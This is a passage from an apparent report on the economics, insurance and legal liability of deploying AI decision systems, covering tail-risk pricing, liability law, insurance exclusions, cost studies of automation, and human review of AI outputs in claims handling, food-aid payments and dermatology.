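instead of zero. The number of cases doesn't appear in this limit, so adding more of them cannot reduce it. Under full automation, q is 2% and the fault adds $200 to the average cost of a claim. The limit is then 784, which is a standard deviation of $28 a claim, nearly 190 times the figure for independent errors. An insurer with a million claims a year would face the same $28 if the fault harmed claims in proportion.

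Human examiners who learned from the same manual may also all misread the same clause, so the example favors them by assuming they cause no large loss when they work alone. But a hundred examiners are unlikely to change their reading overnight, and some would probably object to an instruction that denied thousands of valid claims.

The same problem affects companies that insure deployers. If many of their customers rent the same model, one bad update could produce claims from all of them at once. Xu and colleagues conclude that coverage for such shared failures needs payment limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop, in addition to accurate pricing of each customer's risk.

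### Putting a price on the tail

To calculate conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, use a standard formula:

CVaR_β(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − β) }

where Z is the loss, ν a trial cut-off and β the level, which is 95% for CVaR95. Take only the large loss under partial deferral. The best cut-off is zero, and the formula gives $200,000 / 0.05, or $4 million. The worst 5% of years consist of 1% with a $20 million loss and 4% with none, and their average is $4 million. For full automation, where the fault is twice as likely, CVaR95 is $8 million.

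A firm that wants to avoid large losses can add a risk loading to each option's expected cost, set as a percentage of CVaR. Partial deferral beats people alone by $120,000 a year, which is 3% of $4 million, so the insurer should not deploy if its loading is above 3%. A 3% loading isn't very cautious, since at a capital cost of 8% a year, $120,000 pays for keeping $1.5 million in reserve against a possible loss of $20 million.

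CVaR95 can also fail to distinguish a survivable loss from a ruinous one. For a single possible loss with a yearly chance below 5%, it is always twenty times the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $20 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $200 million therefore both have a CVaR95 of $4 million, though the second loss could destroy a firm that would survive the first. At the 99.9% level, CVaR is $20 million for the first and $200 million for the second. A deployer that a rare loss could ruin should choose the CVaR level with that loss in mind.

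Insurers that sell cover for such losses charge a loading as well. Xu and colleagues propose the premium

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR95(L)

where L is the loss covered, θ a margin on expected claims and λ the charge for tail risk. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's formula is similar, but applies the tail charge only to the part of CVaR above the expected payout. With the 5% margin and 0.3 tail charge from Xu and colleagues' worked example, full cover for the large loss under partial deferral would cost $1.41 million a year. With the 15% and 6% that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use in a medical case study, it would cost $458,000. The most the insurer could pay and still prefer partial deferral to people alone is $320,000. The first figure is rough, since Xu and colleagues designed their formula for single tasks instead of a year's claims, but neither premium is close to affordable here.

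A firm can also keep the risk and hold capital against it. In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's model, an uninsured firm deploys only if

revenue > E[S] + ρ × γ × CVaR(S)

where S is the loss, ρ the cost of capital and γ the capital required per dollar of tail risk. They set ρ at 8% and γ at 4, which amounts to a loading of 32%, more than ten times what the claims example can bear. No capital rule for AI liability exists, so they borrow γ from bank regulation. A firm that regulators don't oblige to hold such capital may use a far lower figure, or none.

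### Checking the dangerous step

Insurance only moves a loss to someone else, whereas review can prevent it. Xu and colleagues include both in a test of whether an AI agent is worth using on a particular task. For each possible action b, which may be to let the agent proceed, send its work to review, confine it to a sandbox or stop it, they calculate

G_b = expected claim + λ × CVaR + cost of the control + administration − value of the task to the customer.

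Using the agent is viable if the lowest G_b is zero or less.

In one example, a coding agent repairs a date parser and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten steps only read files, and nearly all the risk comes from making the update without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Saving a few hundred dollars of a programmer's time wouldn't justify that premium, but a person could check the one dangerous step before it took effect.

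Xu and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 records of real coding agents, with simulated losses. More accurate premiums did not change the size of the tail losses. Reviewing tasks only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72%, and required reviewing 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule that intervened on every dangerous type of action affected 25.7% of tasks, and CVaR95 was over 60% higher than with selective review.

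These figures support selective review, but they are weak evidence about premiums. The losses come from rules that Xu and colleagues calibrated to public incidents, because no body of settled claims for AI agents exists. An expert accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but is little evidence that the dollar amounts are right. One result also conflicts with the definition of viability. With no tail charge, 91.6% of simulated tasks are viable under the "best" control policy, compared with 100% when every agent is allowed to proceed. A true minimum over a set of actions that includes letting the agent proceed could never do worse than that action, so the simulated policy cannot be optimal.

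### Accuracy and the worst outcomes

A deployer can increase its tail risk simply by tuning a system for accuracy. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki model an AI that reads mammograms and flags those that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold it misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. Accuracy is highest when the system flags every case with at least a 50% chance of cancer, whatever the two kinds of error cost. To minimize CVaR, it should flag cases whose chance of cancer exceeds

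K / (K + L)

where K is the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed cancer, both weighted towards the worst scenarios.

In a simulated cancer screening programme, a missed cancer costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average, but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios. The threshold that minimizes CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios, is therefore a 1.2% chance of cancer. Using the threshold that maximizes accuracy instead raises CVaR95 by 77%. In a second setting, where patients have symptoms or earlier abnormal results, it raises CVaR95 by 297%.

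Maximizing accuracy is a weak baseline in the screening case, however, because only 0.8% of the women have cancer and a system can be over 99% accurate by calling almost everyone healthy. The accuracy-maximizing system does this and finds about 1% of the cancers, so no clinic would knowingly use it. A threshold that minimizes expected loss is a more informative comparison, and its penalty is still 51% in screening and 74% in the second setting. A firm can therefore calculate its expected costs correctly and still carry much more tail risk than it needs to.

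Reducing that risk costs money in ordinary years. The CVaR threshold flags 15.9% of screening examinations instead of 0.8%, and only about 3% of the women it flags have cancer. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki find that an insurance contract requiring the CVaR threshold would do more harm than good for a screening firm that already minimizes expected loss.

The large losses considered here come from scenarios in which errors are unusually expensive, rather than from a broken system. A better threshold for referring claims to review would protect the claims insurer if certain wrongful denials led to costly lawsuits. It would do little about a fault that made the system confidently wrong, because the system would then refer none of the affected claims.

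### Losses the deployer cannot pay

In the calculations so far, the deployer pays for all the harm it causes. If the firm instead has only $5 million to lose, its expected cost from the large loss under full automation falls from $400,000 to $100,000 a year, and its total cost falls from $19.50 to $16.50 a claim. Full automation is then cheaper for the firm than people alone, who still cost $18 a claim, but it remains more expensive once everyone's losses are counted. Policyholders and the bankrupt firm's other creditors bear the remaining $3 a claim.

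Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, argues more generally that a firm that cannot pay a judgment in full treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a firm may take on too many risky activities and spend too little on making them safe. In the claims example, a monitoring tool that cost $150,000 a year and halved the chance of the large loss under full automation would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. The firm with $5 million would save only $50,000, so it wouldn't buy the tool.

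Such a firm also has less reason to insure. A fair premium for full cover under full automation would be $400,000, and three-quarters of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk would buy no cover in this position, and even a cautious firm would buy none if its assets were low enough.

Lawmakers can require firms to have minimum assets or liability insurance, two remedies that Shavell (2005) examines. Insurance makes a firm count the full risk when it decides whether to deploy, but it can also make the firm careless afterwards if the insurer can't observe its precautions. AI partly eases this problem because, as Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki point out, a decision threshold is a single setting, which an insurer can verify from logs and make a condition of cover. An insurer would find it much harder to verify that an examiner reads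 the referred claims.

A real insurance company would normally hold more than $5 million in capital. The problem is more likely to arise with a small company selling AI agents, or with a subsidiary that a larger firm sets up to run them.

### Careful automation can still be too much automation

A deployer that could afford to pay for a large loss may also avoid paying if the law holds it liable only for negligence. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how carefully someone does an activity from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care isn't liable for the accidents that still occur, so the driver has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip, and drives too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm regardless of care, and so has a reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that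 aren't worth the risk.

Suppose courts accept thorough testing and monitoring as due care, and the claims insurer does both. If a fault still causes the $20 million loss, the insurer owes nothing under a negligence rule. Full automation then costs the insurer $15.50 a claim, compared with $18 for people, so negligence law gives it no reason to keep people on the task.

Shavell also explains why courts seldom treat the amount of an activity as part of due care. Courts would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which takes much more knowledge than deciding whether the person drove safely. To judge a decision to automate, a court would need to know the error rates of the system and the staff, the labour costs and the chance of a rare fault. But Shavell expects courts to consider the amount of an activity where the right level is easy to see. A court might therefore find it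 negligent to put an untested system in charge of a dangerous task at all.

When the people a firm may harm are its customers and they know the risk, they will pay less for a riskier service, so the firm bears the cost of that risk even under a negligence rule. This works poorly when customers misjudge the risk, and few policyholders know how often their insurer's software wrongly denies claims. Their contract still protects them, because the insurer must pay a valid claim even if it took reasonable care in reviewing it. For the insurer, negligence law therefore matters mainly for the further harm a wrongful denial causes, such as a patient going without treatment.

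Strict liability applies to few automated decisions in the United States. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally require that an activity carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care, and that it be uncommon. Wrongly denying a claim does not meet the first condition. Using AI to control vehicles or machinery might, but would become less likely to meet the second as more firms did so. Shavell finds no other country that uses the second condition, and argues that American courts should drop it because a dangerous activity does more total harm when it is common.

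### Whether it pays to skip the checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI output gets cheaper and human checking stays expensive, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", even where it harms society. In their model, firms automate a task when automation costs less than a worker's wage, and verify the result only if verification costs less than some budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

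The budget depends on how much of the harm the firm pays for. Catalini and colleagues have each firm increase its verification effort until

marginal cost of effort = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L_a × (increase in the verifiable share of output)

where ϑ is the fraction of the social harm that the firm bears, τ how well the AI's behaviour matches human intent, and L_a the amount of AI labour in use. If ϑ is zero, the right-hand side is zero and firms do no verification. Verification by one firm also helps others, through shared tools and precedents, which gives each firm a further reason to leave it to the rest.

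The claims example offers a simple test. The table shows the cost per claim that the firm itself would bear.

| What the firm pays for | People alone | Full automation | Partial deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | $18.00 | $19.50 | $16.80 |
| Large loss only up to $5 million | $18.00 | $16.50 | $15.30 |
| No part of the large loss | $18.00 | $15.50 | $14.80 |
| Large loss up to $5 million, and $150 of each $200 error | $16.50 | $13.50 | $13.85 |

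Even if the firm pays no part of the large loss, partial deferral to its examiners remains its cheapest option, because ordinary errors are expensive enough to make checking worthwhile. With the $5 million limit, full automation becomes the firm's cheapest option once the firm pays less than about $161 of each $200 ordinary error, even though that option is the most expensive when all losses are counted, including those the firm doesn't pay.

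In claims handling, an insurer could easily profit from its own errors, because it keeps the money if a policyholder never contests a wrongful denial. Catalini and colleagues are therefore right that unverified deployment can be privately rational, but this depends on who pays for errors, not just on AI being cheap.

Their argument is also less general than it sounds. In their model, verification is expensive mainly because the consequences of a decision take a long time to appear. This describes corporate strategy better than insurance claims, which an examiner can check against a policy in minutes. Their analysis of the verification budget takes the amount of deployment as given, so it can't show when a firm would decline to deploy. They leave full formal treatment of these extensions to a later version, and they use historical precedents only as illustrations. One of these, Zillow's home-buying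 business, fits the argument badly, because Zillow itself lost money on the houses it overpaid for and so had a strong reason to stop.

### Who pays under current law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

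The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but under its reasoning a deployer has little hope of shifting blame to its software. The ruling also fits Shavell's distinction, because the tribunal examined the care that Air Canada took over the chatbot's accuracy and did not need to consider whether the airline should have used a chatbot at all. The sum was an ordinary error cost, but if a chatbot misled 10,000 customers in the same way, the total would be about C$6.5 million.

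The European Union has moved closer to strict liability, but mainly for producers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The manufacturer is usually liable, or an importer or other supplier if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A deployer that only uses someone else's system is normally not liable under the directive, but one that builds its own system or substantially modifies one it has bought can count as a manufacturer.

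The directive also limits individuals' claims to death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a wrongly denied insurance claim would not qualify by itself. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. A European insurer that uses AI to decide claims therefore still faces mostly contract law, national negligence law and its own regulators.

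A deployer that pays for a loss may try to recover it from the vendor. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that result from a failure, beyond the price of the service. Contracts also commonly cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees. If the claims insurer pays $300,000 a year for its software, such a cap would limit recovery to 1.5% of a $20 million loss. Some vendors promise to protect customers against copyright claims over AI output, but that promise doesn't cover losses from a wrong decision.

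### Where the law requires a person

Some laws restrict full automation regardless of how much it would save. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Denying an insurance claim would often have such effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

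Firms that rely on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The insurer might therefore be able to automate every first decision if examiners are available for claimants who object. If 4% of claimants asked for a human review, at $15 each, this would add $60,000 a year to the insurer's costs.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 could also apply to a firm that calls its process partial deferral but has examiners accept whatever the system recommends.

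Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for excessive trust in its output, and override or stop it. Deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence and authority. Except in some uses of biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each result, so it doesn't generally prohibit full automation. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but doesn't name claims handling.

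The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

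Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts forms that many insurers use. There are three optional endorsements:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
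- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for harm from products and completed work.

These forms matter less to the claims insurer than their breadth suggests. A general liability policy doesn't normally pay for purely financial losses, so it probably wouldn't have covered wrongful denials anyway. The forms also concern *generative* AI, which creates content such as text, images or code. They probably apply to a language model that reads claims and writes denial letters, but may not apply to a conventional model that only scores claims. They matter more to a firm whose AI gives safety instructions or publishes statements about people.

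Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, is the more relevant policy for a mistaken decision. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other types of policy. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a single automated step in a long process could put a claim in dispute.

There is little evidence of how widely insurers use AI exclusions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to use them. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to introduce its exclusions at that time. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. A deployer has to read its own policy, and read it again at renewal, to know whether it includes one.

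Policies without an exclusion may not cover the loss either. According to Xu and colleagues, existing cyber and software insurance mostly covers breaches, outages and professional errors, and wasn't designed for an agent that takes a harmful action while working as its owner intended. A deployer may have to make a claim to find out whether such a policy applies.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki date the first major product to Munich Re in 2018 and list Armilla AI, Vouch and Relm among the specialists that followed. Armilla's policy, launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, covers losses when a system performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. This would suit an organization worried that its system will deteriorate, but it would be less useful if the system had a rare fault from the beginning that the assessment missed.

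A policy's payment limits may matter more than whether cover exists. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's case study uses the most common limits for US doctors' malpractice insurance, $1 million for each claim and $3 million a year. With those limits, the claims insurer would bear at least $17 million of a $20 million loss. The policy would help with a few expensive errors but would leave most of a rare, very large loss uninsured.

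Better records would eventually narrow the range of premiums, but they will accumulate slowly. To estimate a 1% yearly chance of a large loss to within half a percentage point, an insurer would need about 1,500 years of combined experience from independent deployers. Fifteen hundred firms could supply that in a year if each used a different system, but if they all rented the same model, a year without a failure would be closer to one observation than to 1,500.

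## Estimates of what automating and abstaining cost

Researchers can measure some parts of the yearly total, including the cost of building a system, the accuracy a task requires and the labour it takes, better than they can measure the chance of a large loss. Several studies use such measurements to model where automation would pay.

### Visual tasks in US businesses

A bakery could use a camera and a trained model to spot spoiled ingredients. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that bakers spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each would save about $14,000 a year by automating this work, much less than the system would cost.

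Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks across US businesses, from inspecting products to reading medical scans. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of building a system that accurate, and compared that with the cost of the labour the system would replace. Only 23% of the pay for these tasks went to work that was worth automating. They assumed that a firm would use a system only if it matched a competent worker, so they did not account for partial automation.

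Li and colleagues include that option in their calibration, which covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations. In an online survey, 3,778 people familiar with these occupations estimated how often workers make mistakes on each task, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. A language model, GPT-4o, estimated how many separate visual judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers checked its answers. The team also trained image models under 80 combinations of conditions to measure how accuracy improves with more data, longer training and larger models.

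If each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating makes up 10.8% of the pay for visual work that AI could technically do: 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

The share worth automating fully is therefore about a tenth of the earlier estimate, even though the two studies involved several of the same researchers and used the same task list and much of the same cost data. Li and colleagues made stricter assumptions. They require a system to match the typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one, assume it is retrained six times a year instead of once, and count only the visual part of each task as a saving. Each choice is defensible, but a tenfold difference suggests neither percentage is precise.

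### How accuracy and scale drive the result

Automating a task costs more when the task requires higher accuracy, because the last few errors are the most expensive to remove. In the cost formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of training examples needed by more than 300. The data behind the formula stop at 95% accuracy, but about 40% of the tasks need more than that, so the cost estimates for those tasks are extrapolations.

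Tasks with many categories also cost more to automate. From a fitted relationship, Li and colleagues estimate that a small model with modest training saves 80% of the labour of sorting images into two categories, while a model 20 times as large, with four times the data and five times as many training steps, saves 91%. For 500 categories, the small model saves 35% and the large one 75%. This helps explain why the share of work that could be automated differs between occupations. If firms in the same industry shared systems, automation could replace 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, who look for a few kinds of object, but about 6% for zoologists, who may have to distinguish about 260 kinds of animal.

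Scale matters because the engineering cost is mostly fixed. Li and colleagues base this cost on a single IBM forecasting project, which cost $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain, in 2024 prices. Over five years this is equivalent to about $770,000 a year, before any spending on data or computing. In the claims example, partial deferral saves the insurer only $700,000 a year in labour and computing, so at this price the insurer should not deploy. Even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of pay worth automating rose only from 23% to 49%. For the other half, individual firms do too little of each task to justify even a small team.

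Li and colleagues' estimates are much higher when firms share systems. If all the firms in an industry group used one system for each task, 96.7% of the pay would be worth automating. With one system for the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6%, and only 3.8% of the pay would go to partly automated work. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this only where firms continue to build systems separately.

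Svanberg and colleagues estimate 88% for economy-wide sharing, but they doubt that firms will share systems so widely in the near future. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not recognize cancer in ultrasound scans. Firms may also refuse to release the data a shared system needs, and a vendor has to win over each customer separately.

### Rented language models

Many firms already share the same language models, which they rent from a few providers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* nevertheless argues that the economics are similar to those of computer vision, where fitting a general model to each business drives up the cost. Li and colleagues also expect their results to extend to language models, which show the same diminishing returns to data and computing. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that two differences make language tasks cheaper to automate: language models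 transfer better between settings, and firms often have plenty of text to train them on.

The cost of running a language model is rarely the obstacle to automating a task. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks of the kind used in paid online experiments. The best models got 82.5% of answers right for less than 25 cents a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. If an error cost $200, as in the claims example, the best models' 17.5% error rate would add an average of $35 a task, more than 140 times the cost of running them.

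The 11% estimate is therefore a poor guide for a firm that can rent a model accurate enough for its task, though the firm still needs enough cases to cover the cost of integration and testing.

### Checking food-aid payments

A public agency may instead have to choose whether to use AI to help check decisions that people make first. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income US households buy food. Its payment error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs from October 2027, though a farm bill before the Senate would delay this.

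*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways of choosing what an experienced reviewer should double-check before a household receives benefits. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search selected parts of the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

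The simulation uses real errors that state auditors found in 2024 and a hypothetical AI. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are correct. It can't flag income that an applicant never reported. A reviewer spends five minutes on a flag and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, a reviewer needs ten minutes to search one category, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

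Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much as combined review. AI flags alone could get California below 6% quickly, but not Massachusetts, where the AI could not detect enough of the errors.

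The number of successful jurisdictions depends on what the AI can detect and on what reviewers do with its flags:

| Assumption | AI flags alone | Combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
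| AI detects only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 27 |

Failed corrections harm combined review more than missed flags do, because a reviewer may still search a case later if the AI flags nothing in it, but no one searches a flagged case any further.

The sevenfold difference in cost is less certain than the counts in the table. At $40 an hour, checking a flag costs $3.33 and leads to a correction 64% of the time, so each correction costs $5.21. An ordinary search costs $6.67 and works at most half the time, so even if reviewers searched only categories that contained errors, each success would cost $13.33, over 2.5 times as much as a correction from a flag. The assumed search time also looks long. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes,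 whereas the simulation allows 20. Halving the search time reduces the cost ratio from 7 to 3.5. Raising the success rate of ordinary searches to 80% reduces it to 2.8.

These costs cover only reviewers' time, not building the AI, connecting it to state systems or correcting the errors it finds. The starting error rates are also generally a few percentage points below the official ones, because the public data omit households that were ineligible for benefits. Some states would therefore find the threshold harder to reach than the simulation suggests.

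The simulation supports review more strongly than it supports AI. Review generally costs much less than even the lowest penalty, so 25 of the 27 jurisdictions could justify risk-based review without any AI flags. In those jurisdictions, AI is worth building only if it costs less than the reviewer time it saves. A state that would otherwise spend $3.5 million a year on risk-based review would save about $3 million at the median ratio, or $2.5 million if the ratio were 3.5.

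### The cost of waiting for a better system

The SNAP penalty gives states a price for leaving errors uncorrected, but an organization usually has to estimate what it loses by declining to automate. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes an early estimate by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared two policies for driverless cars. Under the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. Under the second, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years instead of 40. By 2070, the first policy saves 1.1 million lives and the second saves 580,000.

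Waiting to deploy automated vehicles did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 scenarios the researchers ran. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists what the model varies, including how widely people adopt the cars, how much more they travel, how quickly the cars improve and whether owners can upgrade them.

Most of the benefit comes long after the cars go on sale. Over 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent only about 370 deaths a year. The total of 1.1 million therefore depends on forecasts of later improvement and adoption, and one of those forecasts was wrong, since consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. RAND also assumes that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from small test fleets, waiting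 would lead to fewer extra deaths.

Kalra thought the right time to release driverless cars was probably somewhere between the two policies, rather than as soon as the cars were slightly safer than people. A backlash after one crash could halt the industry. Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, but RAND says neither the spouse nor the spouse's employers influenced the research.

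A carmaker may have to pay for crashes its cars cause, but it gains from the crashes they prevent only if buyers pay more for safety. A firm can therefore underestimate the social cost of abstaining, just as a firm with limited assets can underestimate the social cost of a large loss.

### Waiting lists in dermatology

Dermatology in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) is a more recent example. NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) reports that about 60% of the 1.2 million dermatology referrals each year are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and that only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Meanwhile, people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait. In July 2024 the backlog was 441,000 appointments, and only 63% of appointments took place within the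 18-week target.

The AI system DERM assesses photographs of skin lesions. It removes people whose lesions it classifies as benign from the urgent pathway and refers the rest to a dermatologist, which is a form of partial deferral. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, find that DERM could halve the number of patients referred to specialists while still identifying 95% of skin cancers. At those rates, if 60 of 1,000 people urgently referred had cancer, DERM would clear about 500 people, including three with cancer. Dermatologists also miss some cancers, and NICE considers that DERM may be about as accurate as they are.

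DERM costs £30 per referral, and a remote review by NHS staff adds £8.20. If staff reviewed only the 500 people whom DERM did not clear, the total for 1,000 referrals would be £34,100, or about £68 for each person cleared. This compares well with the cost of a specialist appointment only if that person would otherwise have needed one. Many clinics already have dermatologists review photographs remotely. If those reviews also cost about £8.20, DERM would cost £30,000 and save £4,100 of staff time. It would be worthwhile there only if it cleared more people than the dermatologists do, or if the dermatologists' time were worth much more than its price because other patients are waiting.

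An NHS report gave a more favourable estimate of £86 saved per case and £2.30 returned for every £1 invested, according to *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024). If the £86 is a gross saving, these figures imply a net saving of about £49 per case and a cost of about £37, close to the £38.20 for DERM plus a staff review. But Walton and colleagues concluded that the evidence on accuracy was too limited for a full economic assessment, and NICE found it unclear whether DERM would free any capacity for patients with other conditions.

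NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects the missing evidence, provided that a health professional also reviews cases involving people with black or brown skin. This is close to the pilot that works best in Tewari's model when an organization can learn from early use. Unlike the cars in RAND's simulation, DERM does not update itself, so wider use won't make it more accurate unless the company acts on the evidence.

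### Missing tail losses and assumed reviewers

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chohlas-Wood accounts for a rare fault that affects many cases at once. In the SNAP simulation, the AI misses each error independently. A real system might misapply a new rule on housing costs and miss the same error in thousands of cases. This omission matters most for widely shared systems, where automation also looks most attractive in the estimates for visual tasks.

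Average outcomes are especially misleading for SNAP because the penalty begins abruptly. A state that pays $2 billion in benefits owes nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and at least $100 million at 6%. The federal government estimates the rate from a sample of cases, so a state that does just enough review to lower its expected rate to 6% has roughly an even chance of paying the penalty. A cautious state would therefore spend more than the minimum cost in the simulation.

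Both studies also make assumptions about how well people work with the system. Li and colleagues assume that workers always raise the result to the required accuracy, and that the time they need falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes. Their evidence for the second assumption is psychology experiments on reaction and reading speeds, which are weak evidence about a radiologist checking a machine's diagnosis. Chohlas-Wood assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, however many false flags they have already seen. If reviewers learned from false flags to dismiss real ones, that rate would fall, and the flagged cases would get no second search.

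## Tests of systems that refer uncertain cases to people

Referring only some claims to people saves the claims insurer money only if the system can tell which ones to refer. Researchers have measured this ability on eye photographs, patient records, IT tickets and river temperatures, with very different results.

### An early test on eye photographs

Doctors examine photographs of the back of the eye for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. In 2019 Raghu and colleagues used such photographs to test their method of dividing cases between an algorithm and doctors. Doctors got about 5.5% of the photographs wrong and the algorithm 4%. The best split reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

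About three-quarters of this improvement came from the algorithm being better than doctors on average. The rest came from choosing which photographs to leave to doctors, which helped for two reasons. First, the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and its error rate on the others averaged nearly 7%. Second, each photograph the algorithm handled freed a doctor to give a second or third opinion on a harder one. Raghu and colleagues could calculate how much these extra opinions helped because the data included several doctors' independent grades for each photograph.

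Even a crude method, sorting the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, beat full automation. The algorithm is less certain when it puts the chance of disease at 50% than when it puts it at 2% or 98%. Sorting with separate models of the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors worked better. The 3.5% figure is probably a little optimistic, though, because Raghu and colleagues compared many possible splits, whereas a deployer has to choose one in advance.

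### AI agents that state their confidence

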